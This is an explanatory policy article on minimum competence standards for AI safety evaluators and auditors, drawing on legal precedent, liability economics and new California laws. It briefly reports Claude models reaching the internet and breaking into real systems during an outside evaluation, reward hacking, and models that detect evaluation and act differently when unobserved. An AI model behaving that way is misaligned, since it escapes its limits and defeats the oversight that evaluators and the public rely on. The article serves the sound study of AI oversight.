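# Minimum competence thresholds for AI safety evaluations and audits

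## What makes an AI safety evaluation or audit competent?

An AI safety evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. An AI safety audit is a structured examination that ends in a verdict on whether a system, a developer's practice or a safety claim meets stated criteria. Companies and governments increasingly rely on both when deciding how to handle frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. In September 2026, executives of six American technology companies signed a White House document with a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). California's governor signed two laws about such evaluators, and nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement supporting independent evaluation, according to Jefferson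 Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

An outside auditor protects nobody from a fault that the auditor could not have found. A competence threshold is meant to guard against this by setting a minimum level of ability that an evaluator, method or audit must demonstrate before anyone relies on the verdict.

### Who tests frontier models, and who acts on the results

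The companies that build the models do much of the testing themselves, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, describes a typical two-stage process in which internal teams assess what a new model can do and then assess the mitigations. Third parties may confirm or supplement the work at either stage. Developers use the results to decide, for example, whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards ship with it, according to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), which warns that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it".

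Governments also run their own tests, in the United States through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, and that all five major American developers had agreed to give it models before release. The agreements are voluntary. According to Edwards (2026), *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, CAISI looks mainly at cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks, and developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Britain's AI Security Institute covers a wider range of topics. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists misuse, effects on society, the ability to act autonomously, and the strength of safeguards.

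Outside organisations do the rest, including the nonprofits METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and SecureBio, which tests the biological capabilities of models. They have usually worked with a model for a short time before its release. In the autumn of 2026, however, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company, and OpenAI named staff from four organisations as "embedded assessors", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

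Different groups use overlapping methods. The AI Security Institute uses automated question sets, with a language model grading the answers against experts' marking schemes. It also sets agent tasks, in which the model being tested must carry out a series of actions, for example to find a hidden "flag" in a target computer system. In red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand. Human uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

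Evaluators can rarely force anyone to act on their results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* traced what happened after 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 had no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. Policymakers took up 40 of a wider set of 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action. The count of company responses cannot include fixes that developers made quietly or without crediting the evaluator, so it probably overstates inaction. Still, someone has to be persuaded to act on an adverse finding before it changes anything, while after a clean result the developer simply goes ahead with the release.

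### How an audit differs from an evaluation

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises the properties of AI systems and of the organisations that run them. It defines verification as confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training. In an audit, a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. An audit may draw on many evaluations. For example, an evaluation might test whether a model can help troubleshoot a virology experiment. An auditor would then judge whether the score, together with the safeguards and the rules on who may use the model, supports the developer's claim that release is safe.

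Evaluations and audits are worth distinguishing because they require different skills. An evaluator has to measure well, while an auditor also has to judge whether the measurements are enough to support the claim. Usage varies, however, and *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) counts exploratory evaluations as audits. The field is weakest at judging whether measurements are sufficient. The AI Security Institute, writing before February 2025, thought the science too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. Developers and outside evaluators who spoke to NPR in September 2026 still considered it far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend.

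### Competence, independence and access

Competence is the ability to find real faults without condemning sound systems. Independence means having no stake in the result. Access is what the auditor may see and use, including the model, internal documents and staff. Stein and colleagues distinguish all three and add capacity, by which they mean staff numbers and money.

Public debate has mostly been about independence and access. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in companies. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit they are careful because they want developers to let them back in. METR has disclosed a milder version of this pressure, since its work with unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. An evaluator can therefore lose some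 independence when the developer is free to withdraw its access.

Even if both problems were solved, evaluators would still need skill. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that an outside party's misconfigured test environment had let Claude models reach the internet and break into real computer systems. The models' cyber safeguards had been deliberately weakened for the evaluation. The evaluator was outside the company and had a suitable version of the model to test, but it did not control its own test.

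### What a competence threshold can attach to

A rule that requires competence has to specify what it checks. It can set a minimum for the individual evaluator, the organisation, the method, the demonstrated ability to find faults, or the conditions of the audit.

Requirements for individuals are the most familiar kind, since doctors and accountants must pass an examination, earn a degree or practice for a number of years. These requirements can show that a person knew the field on the day of the test. They suit AI evaluation less well because the work draws on so many fields. Jefferson Public Radio reports that guidelines from Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues call for experts in fields ranging from privacy and mental health to cybersecurity and physical safety. Because no one person covers that range, Brundage and colleagues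 propose tiered certificates with endorsements for particular specialties. Even a well-chosen certificate cannot guarantee that its holder had time to apply the knowledge on a given job, or did apply it.

An organisation can hire, subcontract or form a consortium to get the breadth of expertise that a single evaluator lacks. Accreditation is formal recognition that an organisation is competent to do specified assessments. Accreditors can check whether the organisation has that breadth, and whether it has procedures for reviewing work and handling conflicts of interest. But accreditation cannot guarantee the quality of any particular audit, because a firm may earn it on the strength of its best people and then assign other staff to the audit.

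For methods, the most detailed guidance among governments comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the work of a group with ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Several of its recommendations could serve as minimum requirements:

- Evaluators should show that a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the concept it is supposed to measure. Refusal rates illustrate the difficulty. Anthropic argues that they and single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops, Business Standard reports.
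- They should put real effort into elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do through better prompts, tools or further training. A poorly elicited model may look harmless when it is merely badly prompted. The opposite error is also possible: the AI Security Institute keeps the tasks it uses for elicitation separate from those it uses for scoring, because reusing them can inflate the result.
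- They should check automated graders against human judgments on a representative sample.

If an evaluation meets such requirements, there is good reason to think that its score means what the evaluator claims. But the evaluator may still miss a danger that nobody thought to test for, or use a sound method carelessly. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has also written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to test them when they believe nobody is watching. For that reason alone, a method that passed every check last year may now fail.

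A threshold can also require evaluators to show that they can find faults. A tester gives them a mix of sound systems and systems with known faults, then counts how many faults they find. This provides direct evidence of their ability, whereas certificates, accreditation and approved methods are reasons to expect it. However, evaluators who find one kind of fault may miss another, and the most important faults may be ones the tester never imagined. The results also become outdated as models change.

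Finally, even the best evaluator needs enough time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, but SecureBio had only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the operating conditions of evaluations, 20 business days or more are often necessary. SecureBio disclosed the shortfall and narrowed its assessment. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. In the AI Security Institute's scheme of test tiers, light, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Standard tests, which include manual work, take one to two weeks, and the deepest tests take several weeks. Four days is therefore enough for roughly the lightest tier, which the institute describes as low in accuracy.

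These conditions include access as well as time. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four embedded assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors may ask to speak to more staff and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. There is even less guidance on computing power, since the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. Minimum conditions help only evaluators who are already capable. The same caution applies to Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can give and involve deeper access at higher levels.

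### Competence thresholds and capability thresholds

A competence threshold applies to the people and methods testing an AI model. AI policy already uses "threshold" in another sense: a capability threshold is a level of ability in the model that triggers extra safeguards. The AI Security Institute describes capability thresholds as specific, testable capabilities that indicate potentially severe risks and should trigger certain actions.

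A capability threshold works only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it. If evaluators elicit a dangerous model's capabilities poorly, the model can score below it and the extra safeguards never come into force. Under Executive Order 14409, for example, which President Trump issued in 2026, American security agencies compare the cyber capabilities of models with a classified threshold. The government asks participating developers for access to models above that threshold for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch errors.

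### Missed faults and false alarms

Two numbers describe how well an auditor tells faulty systems from sound ones. Sensitivity is the share of real faults that the audit finds. The false-positive rate is the share of sound systems that it wrongly flags. Suppose that an auditor examines a hundred models, of which ten have a serious fault and ninety are sound, with these results:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
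|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty models | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Sound models | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| All models | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The auditor catches six of the ten faulty models, a sensitivity of 60%, and wrongly flags nine of the ninety sound ones, a false-positive rate of 10%. That makes 87 of the hundred verdicts right. A second auditor who cleared every model without looking would be right 90 times, despite having a sensitivity of zero. When faults are rare, the share of correct verdicts is almost useless as a measure of competence. The second auditor's verdicts create false assurance, which is confidence based on a clean verdict from an audit that could not have found the fault.

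In practice nobody has this table, because nobody knows in advance which models are faulty. The two kinds of error also come to light in different ways. Each of the nine false alarms goes to a developer who knows the system well and has good reason to dispute the finding. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. Both arrangements prompt a second look at adverse findings.

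The four missed faults get no such second look, since a developer has little reason to appeal against a clean verdict. Testing in tiers can make this worse. The AI Security Institute follows up worrying results in light tests with more intensive tests, so a fault that the light tests miss doesn't trigger further testing. The institute lists such false negatives among its open questions. The fault may then surface only when it causes harm, and someone must still trace that harm back to the audit that should have caught it. A regulator who judged the first auditor by developers' complaints could hear about all nine false alarms and none of the four missed faults.

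## Should competence be checked before an audit or after a failure?

A regulator can require auditors to prove their competence before anyone relies on their verdicts (an ex ante threshold), or it can let them work and examine an audit only once something has gone wrong. If that later review is deferential, the examiner presumes the audit was adequate and overturns it only for clear failure.

The best-developed examples of both approaches come from American law on defence lawyers, government agencies and expert witnesses. Nobody designed either approach for AI audits, so they apply only by analogy, and the rulings below do not bind AI auditors.

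### How deferential review works

The clearest example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Strickland v. Washington* (1984). The defendant, Washington, had pleaded guilty in Florida to three capital murders. Before the sentencing hearing, his lawyer spoke to him and, by telephone, to his wife and mother, but did not look for character witnesses or request a psychiatric examination. The lawyer had come to feel hopeless about the case. He also judged that new evidence would let the prosecution cross-examine Washington and present its own psychiatric evidence. The judge sentenced Washington to death, and Washington argued that he had been denied the effective legal help the Constitution guarantees.

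The Court ruled against him and set a two-part test. A defendant must show that the lawyer's performance was deficient, meaning it fell below an objective standard of reasonableness under prevailing professional norms. The defendant must also show prejudice, meaning a reasonable probability that the result would have been different without the lawyer's errors. The defendant need not prove that the errors more likely than not changed the result, but must show more than a conceivable effect. Judges must "indulge a strong presumption" that the lawyer acted competently.

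The Court's reasons were practical. Hindsight makes almost any losing strategy look foolish. Even the best lawyers would defend the same client in different ways, so detailed rules would interfere with legitimate choices. And if many convictions led to a second trial about the lawyer, fewer lawyers might accept assigned cases. These reasons apply fairly well to AI evaluators, who also work under time pressure and must choose among many reasonable tests. For example, SecureBio narrowed its assessment of OpenAI's Astra model when it had only four days with it. A reviewer following *Strickland* would ask whether the narrower assessment was a reasonable use of four days, even if a longer one would have found more.

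The ruling's presumption of competence fits AI audits badly. The Court presumed that lawyers were competent because it trusted the legal profession to maintain standards that justified doing so. American lawyers must generally pass an examination and be admitted to the bar before they may defend anyone, so the Court was deferring to people who had already been screened. AI auditing has no comparable entry requirement across the field.

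The Court also said that its purpose was to ensure fair trials, and that improving legal representation was a separate goal. Judges may dismiss a claim that clearly fails for lack of prejudice without deciding whether the lawyer performed badly. If courts or regulators handled AI audits this way, they could close a case without learning whether the auditor was competent.

*Strickland* treats conflicts of interest more strictly. If a lawyer actively represented conflicting interests and this harmed the lawyer's performance, courts presume prejudice, partly because the effect of divided loyalty on the defence is so hard to measure. By the same reasoning, if an auditor had a business stake in the developer and visibly softened its work as a result, people harmed by the model might not have to prove what an independent auditor would have found.

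American courts show similar restraint towards government agencies. They usually review an agency's technical findings only to decide whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious". In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that the permanent storage of certain nuclear wastes would have no significant effect on the environment. The Supreme Court upheld the rule 8–0. In May 2025 the Court held that agencies deserve "substantial deference" on the scope and content of environmental impact statements, according to Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025). Even when a court finds a flaw and sends the work back, it need not always suspend the agency's decision in the meantime, as Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* explains.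 This loosely resembles the prejudice requirement in *Strickland*, since in both cases a mistake does not automatically undo the result.

Courts' deference to agencies has limits. Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, contrasts that ruling with the Court's recent refusal to defer to agencies on the meaning of ambiguous statutes. Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *When is Expertise Based Deference Warranted* (2025) stresses that even deferential review is "not toothless", because agencies must still meet minimum standards. It also questions how much deference the Environmental Protection Agency should receive where it has relied on outside scientists rather than in-house expertise. If expertise is the reason for deference, an auditor who wants deference should have to show some expertise first.

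### Screening experts before a jury hears them

American courts are less trusting of expert witnesses. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a federal judge decides whether scientific testimony is reliable enough for a jury to hear. The Supreme Court suggested that judges ask whether the theory can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method goes wrong, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. For an AI auditor, the question about errors would concern sensitivity and the false-positive rate.

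Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires an expert witness to be qualified, rely on enough facts or data, use a reliable method, and apply it reliably to the case. Since an amendment took effect in December 2023, the rule has stated expressly that the party offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. The drafters wanted to correct judges who had admitted doubtful testimony and left juries to decide how much weight to give it.

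Rule 702 therefore puts the burden of proof on the person relying on the expert, who must show that the work is good enough, while *Strickland* puts it on the person challenging the work. Applied to AI, Rule 702's approach would require a developer who cites a clean audit to show that the auditor and the method deserve trust.

The comparison is imperfect in two ways. Judges usually screen experts after the harm that led to the lawsuit has happened, whereas AI auditors would need to be screened before a model's release for the screening to prevent harm. Judges also usually decide by reading reports and hearing arguments about methods, and rarely watch the expert work. Testing auditors on systems with planted faults would provide more direct evidence of competence than most courts see.

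### One flawed audit under both regimes

Suppose a developer hires an auditor to judge whether a model's safeguards stop it from helping criminals break into hospital computers. The auditor sends the model several thousand separate requests. The model refuses nearly all of them, and in March the auditor reports that the safeguards work. But they fail in long conversations, which the auditor never tried. In September, criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's network.

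Under deferential review, nobody examines the audit before September. The hospital knows at once that its systems are down, but it may take months to discover that the attackers used an AI model, and longer to learn that someone had audited the model. The hospital must then prove that a reasonable auditor would have tested long conversations in March. That is difficult in a field with few settled norms, because the auditor can point to others who tested the same way.

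The hospital must also show a reasonable probability that a better audit would have prevented the attack. A better auditor might have found the weakness, but the developer would still have had to fix it or delay the release. The auditor's lawyers could argue that developers often ignore negative findings, citing the Belfer Center's report, which found no proportionate public response to most of the significant findings it traced. A careless auditor is therefore harder to hold responsible if developers tend to ignore audits.

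Under an ex ante threshold, the same auditor would have to take a test in, say, January. An examiner gives it twenty systems, ten of which have safeguards that fail in known ways. Four of those ten fail only in long conversations, and the auditor misses them and falls below the pass mark. The auditor had to prove its competence, and the examiner found the weakness before any hospital lost anything. The developer loses time, however, because it must either wait for the auditor to improve or find another one.

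But the examiner might not have thought of long conversations either. The auditor would then pass, and the official endorsement would make its clean verdict in March more persuasive. An able auditor could also pass in January and do careless work in March. Either way, someone would still have to find out after September what had gone wrong.

### When to regulate and when to rely on liability

The choice resembles an older one in economics, between setting safety requirements in advance and making people pay for the harm they cause, which is called liability. Like deferential review, liability begins with a failure, though it need not presume that the work was adequate. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) names four considerations for choosing between regulation and liability: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party can pay for the harm, whether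 it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability has an advantage when private parties understand the risk better than the authorities do. An AI auditor knows far more than a regulator about the model it audits and the tests it ran, but it may have little idea how many faults it misses, because missed faults so rarely come to light. A regulator that tested many auditors on planted faults would know more about how many they miss. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) analyses a similar case, in which parties underestimate a common element of risk that the regulator knows. A required standard can then correct for the parties taking too little care. For AI audits, this supports a common minimum for finding faults, while leaving auditors free to choose their methods for each model.

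Auditors' limited ability to pay for the harm they cause is a clearer reason to check competence before an audit. An auditor with $10 million can lose no more than that, whether the harm comes to $100 million or $10 billion. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. One remedy is to require minimum assets or liability insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) argues that these requirements can improve incentives but may also exclude people who do worthwhile work and have little money. In AI auditing, they would favour large consulting firms over specialist nonprofits, even though the large firms may not find more faults. Insurance also tends to reduce risk only when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, so an insurer of AI auditors would need some measure of their ability, much as a regulator would.

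Auditors may also escape lawsuits, which is another reason to check competence before an audit. Victims may not know that an AI model was involved, let alone that an auditor missed the fault. In principle, courts can make up for this with higher damages. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains that if injurers pay for only a fraction *q* of the harms they cause, damages of 1/*q* times the harm restore the right incentive. If victims successfully sued over one missed fault in four, an auditor would have to pay four times the harm, which is impossible for an auditor that cannot pay for the harm even once.

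Liability has lower running costs than regulation, since courts have nothing to do until harm occurs. Shavell (2011), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, adds that because courts examine so few cases, they should examine each one in more detail than a regulator would. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* also suggests that lawsuits may be cheaper than regulation for very unlikely events. Many of the worst AI risks may be of this kind. However, a competence threshold costs less than most safety regulation, because the regulator only has to test each auditor from time to time, rather than inspect every audit. Lawsuits are also expensive once they begin. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim.

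The 1983 model shows how strongly limited assets and unlikely lawsuits can affect behaviour. Let *x* be the amount that a party spends on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, and *h* the harm that an accident would cause. The best outcome for society is the level of care that minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. But a party with assets *y*, who faces a lawsuit with probability *q* after an accident, will instead minimise

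*x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*h*, *y*).

The party behaves as if the harm were only *q* times the smaller of *h* and *y*. In a hypothetical example, a missed fault causes $1 billion of harm (*h*), the auditor has $10 million (*y*), and *q* is one in four. The auditor then acts as if only $2.5 million were at stake. If the probability of an accident is 1/(1 + *x*), where *x* is spending on care in thousands of dollars, the auditor should spend $999,000, which would reduce the probability to 0.1%. It will actually spend $49,000, which leaves a probability of 2%, twenty times as high.

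Regulation leads to a different mistake in the model. The regulator cannot see how much risk each party creates, so it must require the same level of care from all of them. Suppose that half of all audits are of models that could cause $1 billion of harm and half are of models that could cause $10 million. With the same formula, the best single standard is about $710,000 of care per audit, which is too little for the more dangerous models and about seven times too much for the others. The standard is still far better than liability alone in this example, with an average cost of care and expected harm of about $1.4 million per audit, compared with more than $10 million under liability.

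Shavell analyzes injurers who create the danger, whereas an AI auditor fails to catch a danger that the developer created. A developer that expected to pay for any harm would have a reason to hire a good auditor even if no rule required it. The case for competence thresholds is therefore weaker where developers can afford to pay and victims can trace the harm to them. It remains strong for catastrophes whose damages would exceed even a large developer's assets.

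### How minimum standards can help, and why they may be too high

Even a client who wants a good audit may not be able to recognise one. Leland's 1979 article *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* examines when a minimum standard improves markets with this problem.

Imagine three auditors whose work is worth $20,000, $60,000 and $100,000 to a client, and who could earn $14,000, $42,000 and $70,000 in other jobs. A client who cannot tell them apart will pay no more than the average value, $60,000. The best auditor can earn more elsewhere, so they leave. The client will then pay no more than $40,000, the average value of the other two, so the middle auditor also leaves and only the worst one remains.

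Now a regulator bars anyone whose work is worth less than $60,000. Clients can expect an average value of $80,000, which is enough to keep the two better auditors in the market. The value of the audits, minus what the auditors could have earned elsewhere, rises from $6,000 to $48,000. A minimum of $100,000 would be too strict because it would exclude the middle auditor and reduce the gain to $30,000.

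Leland concluded that a profession that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high, because a strict standard makes practitioners scarce and lets those who remain charge more. They have less reason to care about clients who pay more or go without, or about competitors who lose their work. According to a summary of the model on the Healthcare Economist blog, a profession could set the standard too high or too low, and certification would probably be better than licensing. Certification tells clients who meets a standard but does not stop anyone else from practising.

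The model depends on good practitioners having better alternatives than bad ones. Metzger, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, found that several of Leland's conclusions fail if better suppliers have worse alternatives. But Leland's assumption seems reasonable for AI. The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency that studied AI accountability in 2024, reported one large developer's comment that people with red-teaming skills are concentrated inside private AI laboratories. The best evaluators presumably have attractive job offers from the companies they evaluate.

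Other economists doubt that minimum standards help clients at all. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018) described the argument that prices already fall to reflect the presence of charlatans, and that driving them out reduces competition and makes everyone pay more. That argument is weaker for AI audits, because a developer who hires a bad auditor gets the discount while other people bear much of the risk. In the earlier example, the low price of the March audit does not help the hospital in September. *The Costs and Benefits of Occupational Regulation* (Cox and Foster, 1990) accepts that licensing may help when clients cannot judge quality and mistakes are serious, as in emergency medicine.

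AI audits also differ from Leland's market because a client eager to release its model might prefer an auditor who finds little. Evaluators might make the standard too strict if they wrote it themselves, but developers would have a reason to make it too lenient.

### The case against early thresholds

The most immediate objection to checking competence before an audit is that there may be too few good evaluators. In 2024 the NTIA found that the supply of capable evaluators lagged behind AI innovation, and it quoted one company's view that the field was not mature enough for mandatory outside audits. *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* (Faveri, Auld and Renckens, 2024) likewise warned that governments could not assume there would be enough auditors for the audits they planned. These accounts are two years old, but excluding teams that fail a threshold would still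 reduce the number of assessments that can be done. If a full assessment takes 20 business days, one team can complete about a dozen a year, so each excluded team reduces capacity by that many.

Supporters of thresholds can reply that an auditor who misses most faults adds little to the supply of useful audits. That reply is weaker for middling auditors. If one auditor finds 60% of faults, a second who also finds 60% would raise the total to 84%, if the two miss faults independently. A threshold of 70% would exclude both, even though together they find more faults than a single auditor who barely passes. However, two auditors who each wrongly flag 10% of sound systems would together flag up to 20%. A regulator could therefore let teams take the test jointly and judge the combined result.

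Competence requirements could also exclude newcomers. The NTIA warned that credentials could "artificially constrain the supply of evaluators" if they were too strict or if too few bodies controlled them. Requiring years of experience or a large staff would protect established firms and keep out a small group with a new method. Performance-based criteria avoid much of this problem because an examiner can count the faults each candidate finds without considering education or staff size.

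Provisional licences would let new evaluators start work before they have a record. A newcomer might audit lower-risk models or work alongside an approved auditor, but its verdict alone would not be enough to support a release. This only helps if newcomers can move on to a full licence. Otherwise they would remain junior partners to established firms instead of competing with them.

Faveri and colleagues worried about the opposite danger, that competition between organisations selling training and certificates to AI auditors would lower standards. The easiest way for these organisations to attract customers is to offer a quicker, cheaper course, which could leave many certified auditors with little skill. They recommended that governments set minimum requirements for training and credentials, as a "floor" for competence. A profession's incentive to restrict entry and a certifier's incentive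 to sell easy certificates are both reasons to give the final decision on the standard to someone who does not profit from it.

Early thresholds may also become outdated as models change. A test built around single requests would not have helped catch the fault in the hospital example. To limit this problem, a regulator could make each pass valid for a year, for example, and end it sooner if a new kind of model made the old test irrelevant. But frequent retesting costs money, which would be hardest on small evaluators. The regulator could pay for the tests, since the public benefits from knowing the results.

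### Using both

Checks before an audit and review after a failure can support each other. In Shavell's model, the best policy is generally to require a minimum level of care and also hold parties liable for harm. Those who create the greatest risks then do more than the minimum, because they have the most to lose in court. The regulator can therefore set a lower minimum than it would need without liability. This would suit AI auditing, because a lower threshold would exclude fewer evaluators.

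The benefit disappears if liability is too weak. In the numerical example, fear of a lawsuit led the auditor to spend only $49,000, while the best required standard was $710,000. Liability would not persuade anyone to exceed the standard, so lowering the standard would make audits worse. Lawmakers who want a lower threshold would first have to strengthen liability, for example by requiring insurance or making auditors keep records that let investigators connect a failure with the tests that missed it.

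Lawmakers must also decide how much passing a competence test should protect an auditor in court. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that compliance with standards set in advance should sometimes rule out liability and sometimes only reduce penalties, because the risk of lawsuits can discourage valuable innovation. Full protection seems too generous for AI auditors, because a test of ability cannot show that an auditor made a proper effort on a later audit. California's SB 813 raises the separate question of what weight a completed audit should have as evidence.

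A more modest reward would be a presumption, like the one in *Strickland*, that auditors did reasonable work if they had recently passed a test relevant to the job. If something went wrong, auditors whose pass had expired, or who had worked outside the field of their test, would have to prove that their work was reasonable. This would give evaluators a reason to take the test even where the law did not require it. The test would also provide the screening that the Supreme Court could assume lawyers had already passed.

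To improve the threshold, reviewers would have to depart from *Strickland* in one respect. They should decide whether an audit was deficient even when the victim cannot show that a better audit would have prevented the harm. The hospital might lose its case because the developer would have released the model anyway, but the examiners would still learn that the auditor had ignored long conversations. They could then add that kind of fault to the next test for all auditors.

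## What do existing laws require of AI auditors?

California was the first American state to regulate who may audit AI systems, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 requires certain auditors to register with the state, and SB 813 lets auditors apply for official recognition as experts. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. New York City requires some audits, and the European Union has detailed rules for the bodies that check certain AI products before sale. Most of these rules require credentials, staff or procedures, but don't specify how to measure an auditor's ability to find faults.

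### Registration in California

AB 1405 covers people and firms that carry out a "covered AI audit" on someone else's behalf. The text of the law, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An earlier California law, SB 53, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. An auditor who checked whether a developer had followed its framework would probably need to register under AB 1405. An evaluator who only measured whether a model could help someone make a pathogen might not, because that tests the model, not the company's controls. The registry could therefore leave out some of the evaluators whose results matter most to a release decision.

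An auditor registers with California's Government Operations Agency by paying an annual fee and submitting its contact details, the state laws under which it audits, any relevant certifications, a description of its services in no more than 500 words, and its standard operating procedure. The agency publishes the information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The law doesn't require an examination, a minimum amount of experience or a sample audit.

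One item comes close to requiring evidence of ability, because the auditor must describe the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods. An auditor that claimed to find 90% of serious faults would have to explain how it got that number, but the requirement doesn't affect auditors that make no such claims.

Under AB 1405, the team a registered auditor assigns to an audit must together have the knowledge, skills and abilities to do it well, including any special expertise the subject demands. However, the auditor decides for itself whether its team meets this standard. The agency checks only paperwork before an audit, and in practice it reviews competence only if someone reports a violation and it chooses to investigate. It can then remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General, after giving the auditor notice and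 a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal.

The law does not presume that the auditor did good work, so the agency need not defer to the auditor in its review. But the review depends on complaints, and developers have little reason to complain about faults an auditor missed. The auditor's own employees, however, may know that a team lacked the skills for a job, and AB 1405 bars auditors from silencing or punishing staff who report violations to the state. Those employees may be the best chance of exposing a weak audit before the fault it missed causes harm.

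The law also requires the auditor's report to describe the results, ways to fix each deficiency where appropriate, any matters within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess, and material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. In the hospital example, an auditor who planned to test long conversations but ran out of time would have to disclose that, while one who never thought of testing them would not know to disclose the omission. The report goes to the developer, and the law does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the agency. But the auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years, so an investigator could reconstruct the work after a failure.

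AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on independence, integrity and team skills if they follow their profession's standards. Those standards require professional competence and due care, but an accounting licence isn't evidence that someone knows AI. When the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. The board may then have to decide whether the accountant was competent to audit an AI model.

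The independence rules are more specific than the competence rule. Auditors may not examine their own work or take on an audit if a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone who, as an employee of the developer in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from working for the developer for 12 months after an audit, but the final law bars individuals only from seeking or accepting a job there while they are working on the audit. This change weakens independence, although it may make it easier to recruit able evaluators who don't want to rule out working for a developer later.

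The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of the bill, partly because it saw no objective standards for judging auditors. According to Citizen Portal, its representative told a committee that this made the bill premature, and that a registry without clear standards would promote "inconsistent or questionable audit quality". The final law only partly answers this objection. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards, but only as far as appropriate ones are available. The agency may adopt further professional standards on competence, so it could perhaps introduce a test later without a new law, though this would add to the cost. The agency estimated in 2025 that an earlier version of the scheme, with enrolment and a way to report misconduct, would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405*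 (2025).

### California's official experts

SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier in which the Government Operations Agency can designate an auditor as an independent verification organization (IVO). The auditor must have "demonstrated expertise" in assessing AI risks and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), applicants must submit qualifications that show their competence, the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and any documents the agency needs to check the application.

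The agency must write the criteria for designation. At a minimum, it has to consider whether an applicant can assess risks, has staff with "sufficient technical expertise", manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from those companies at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

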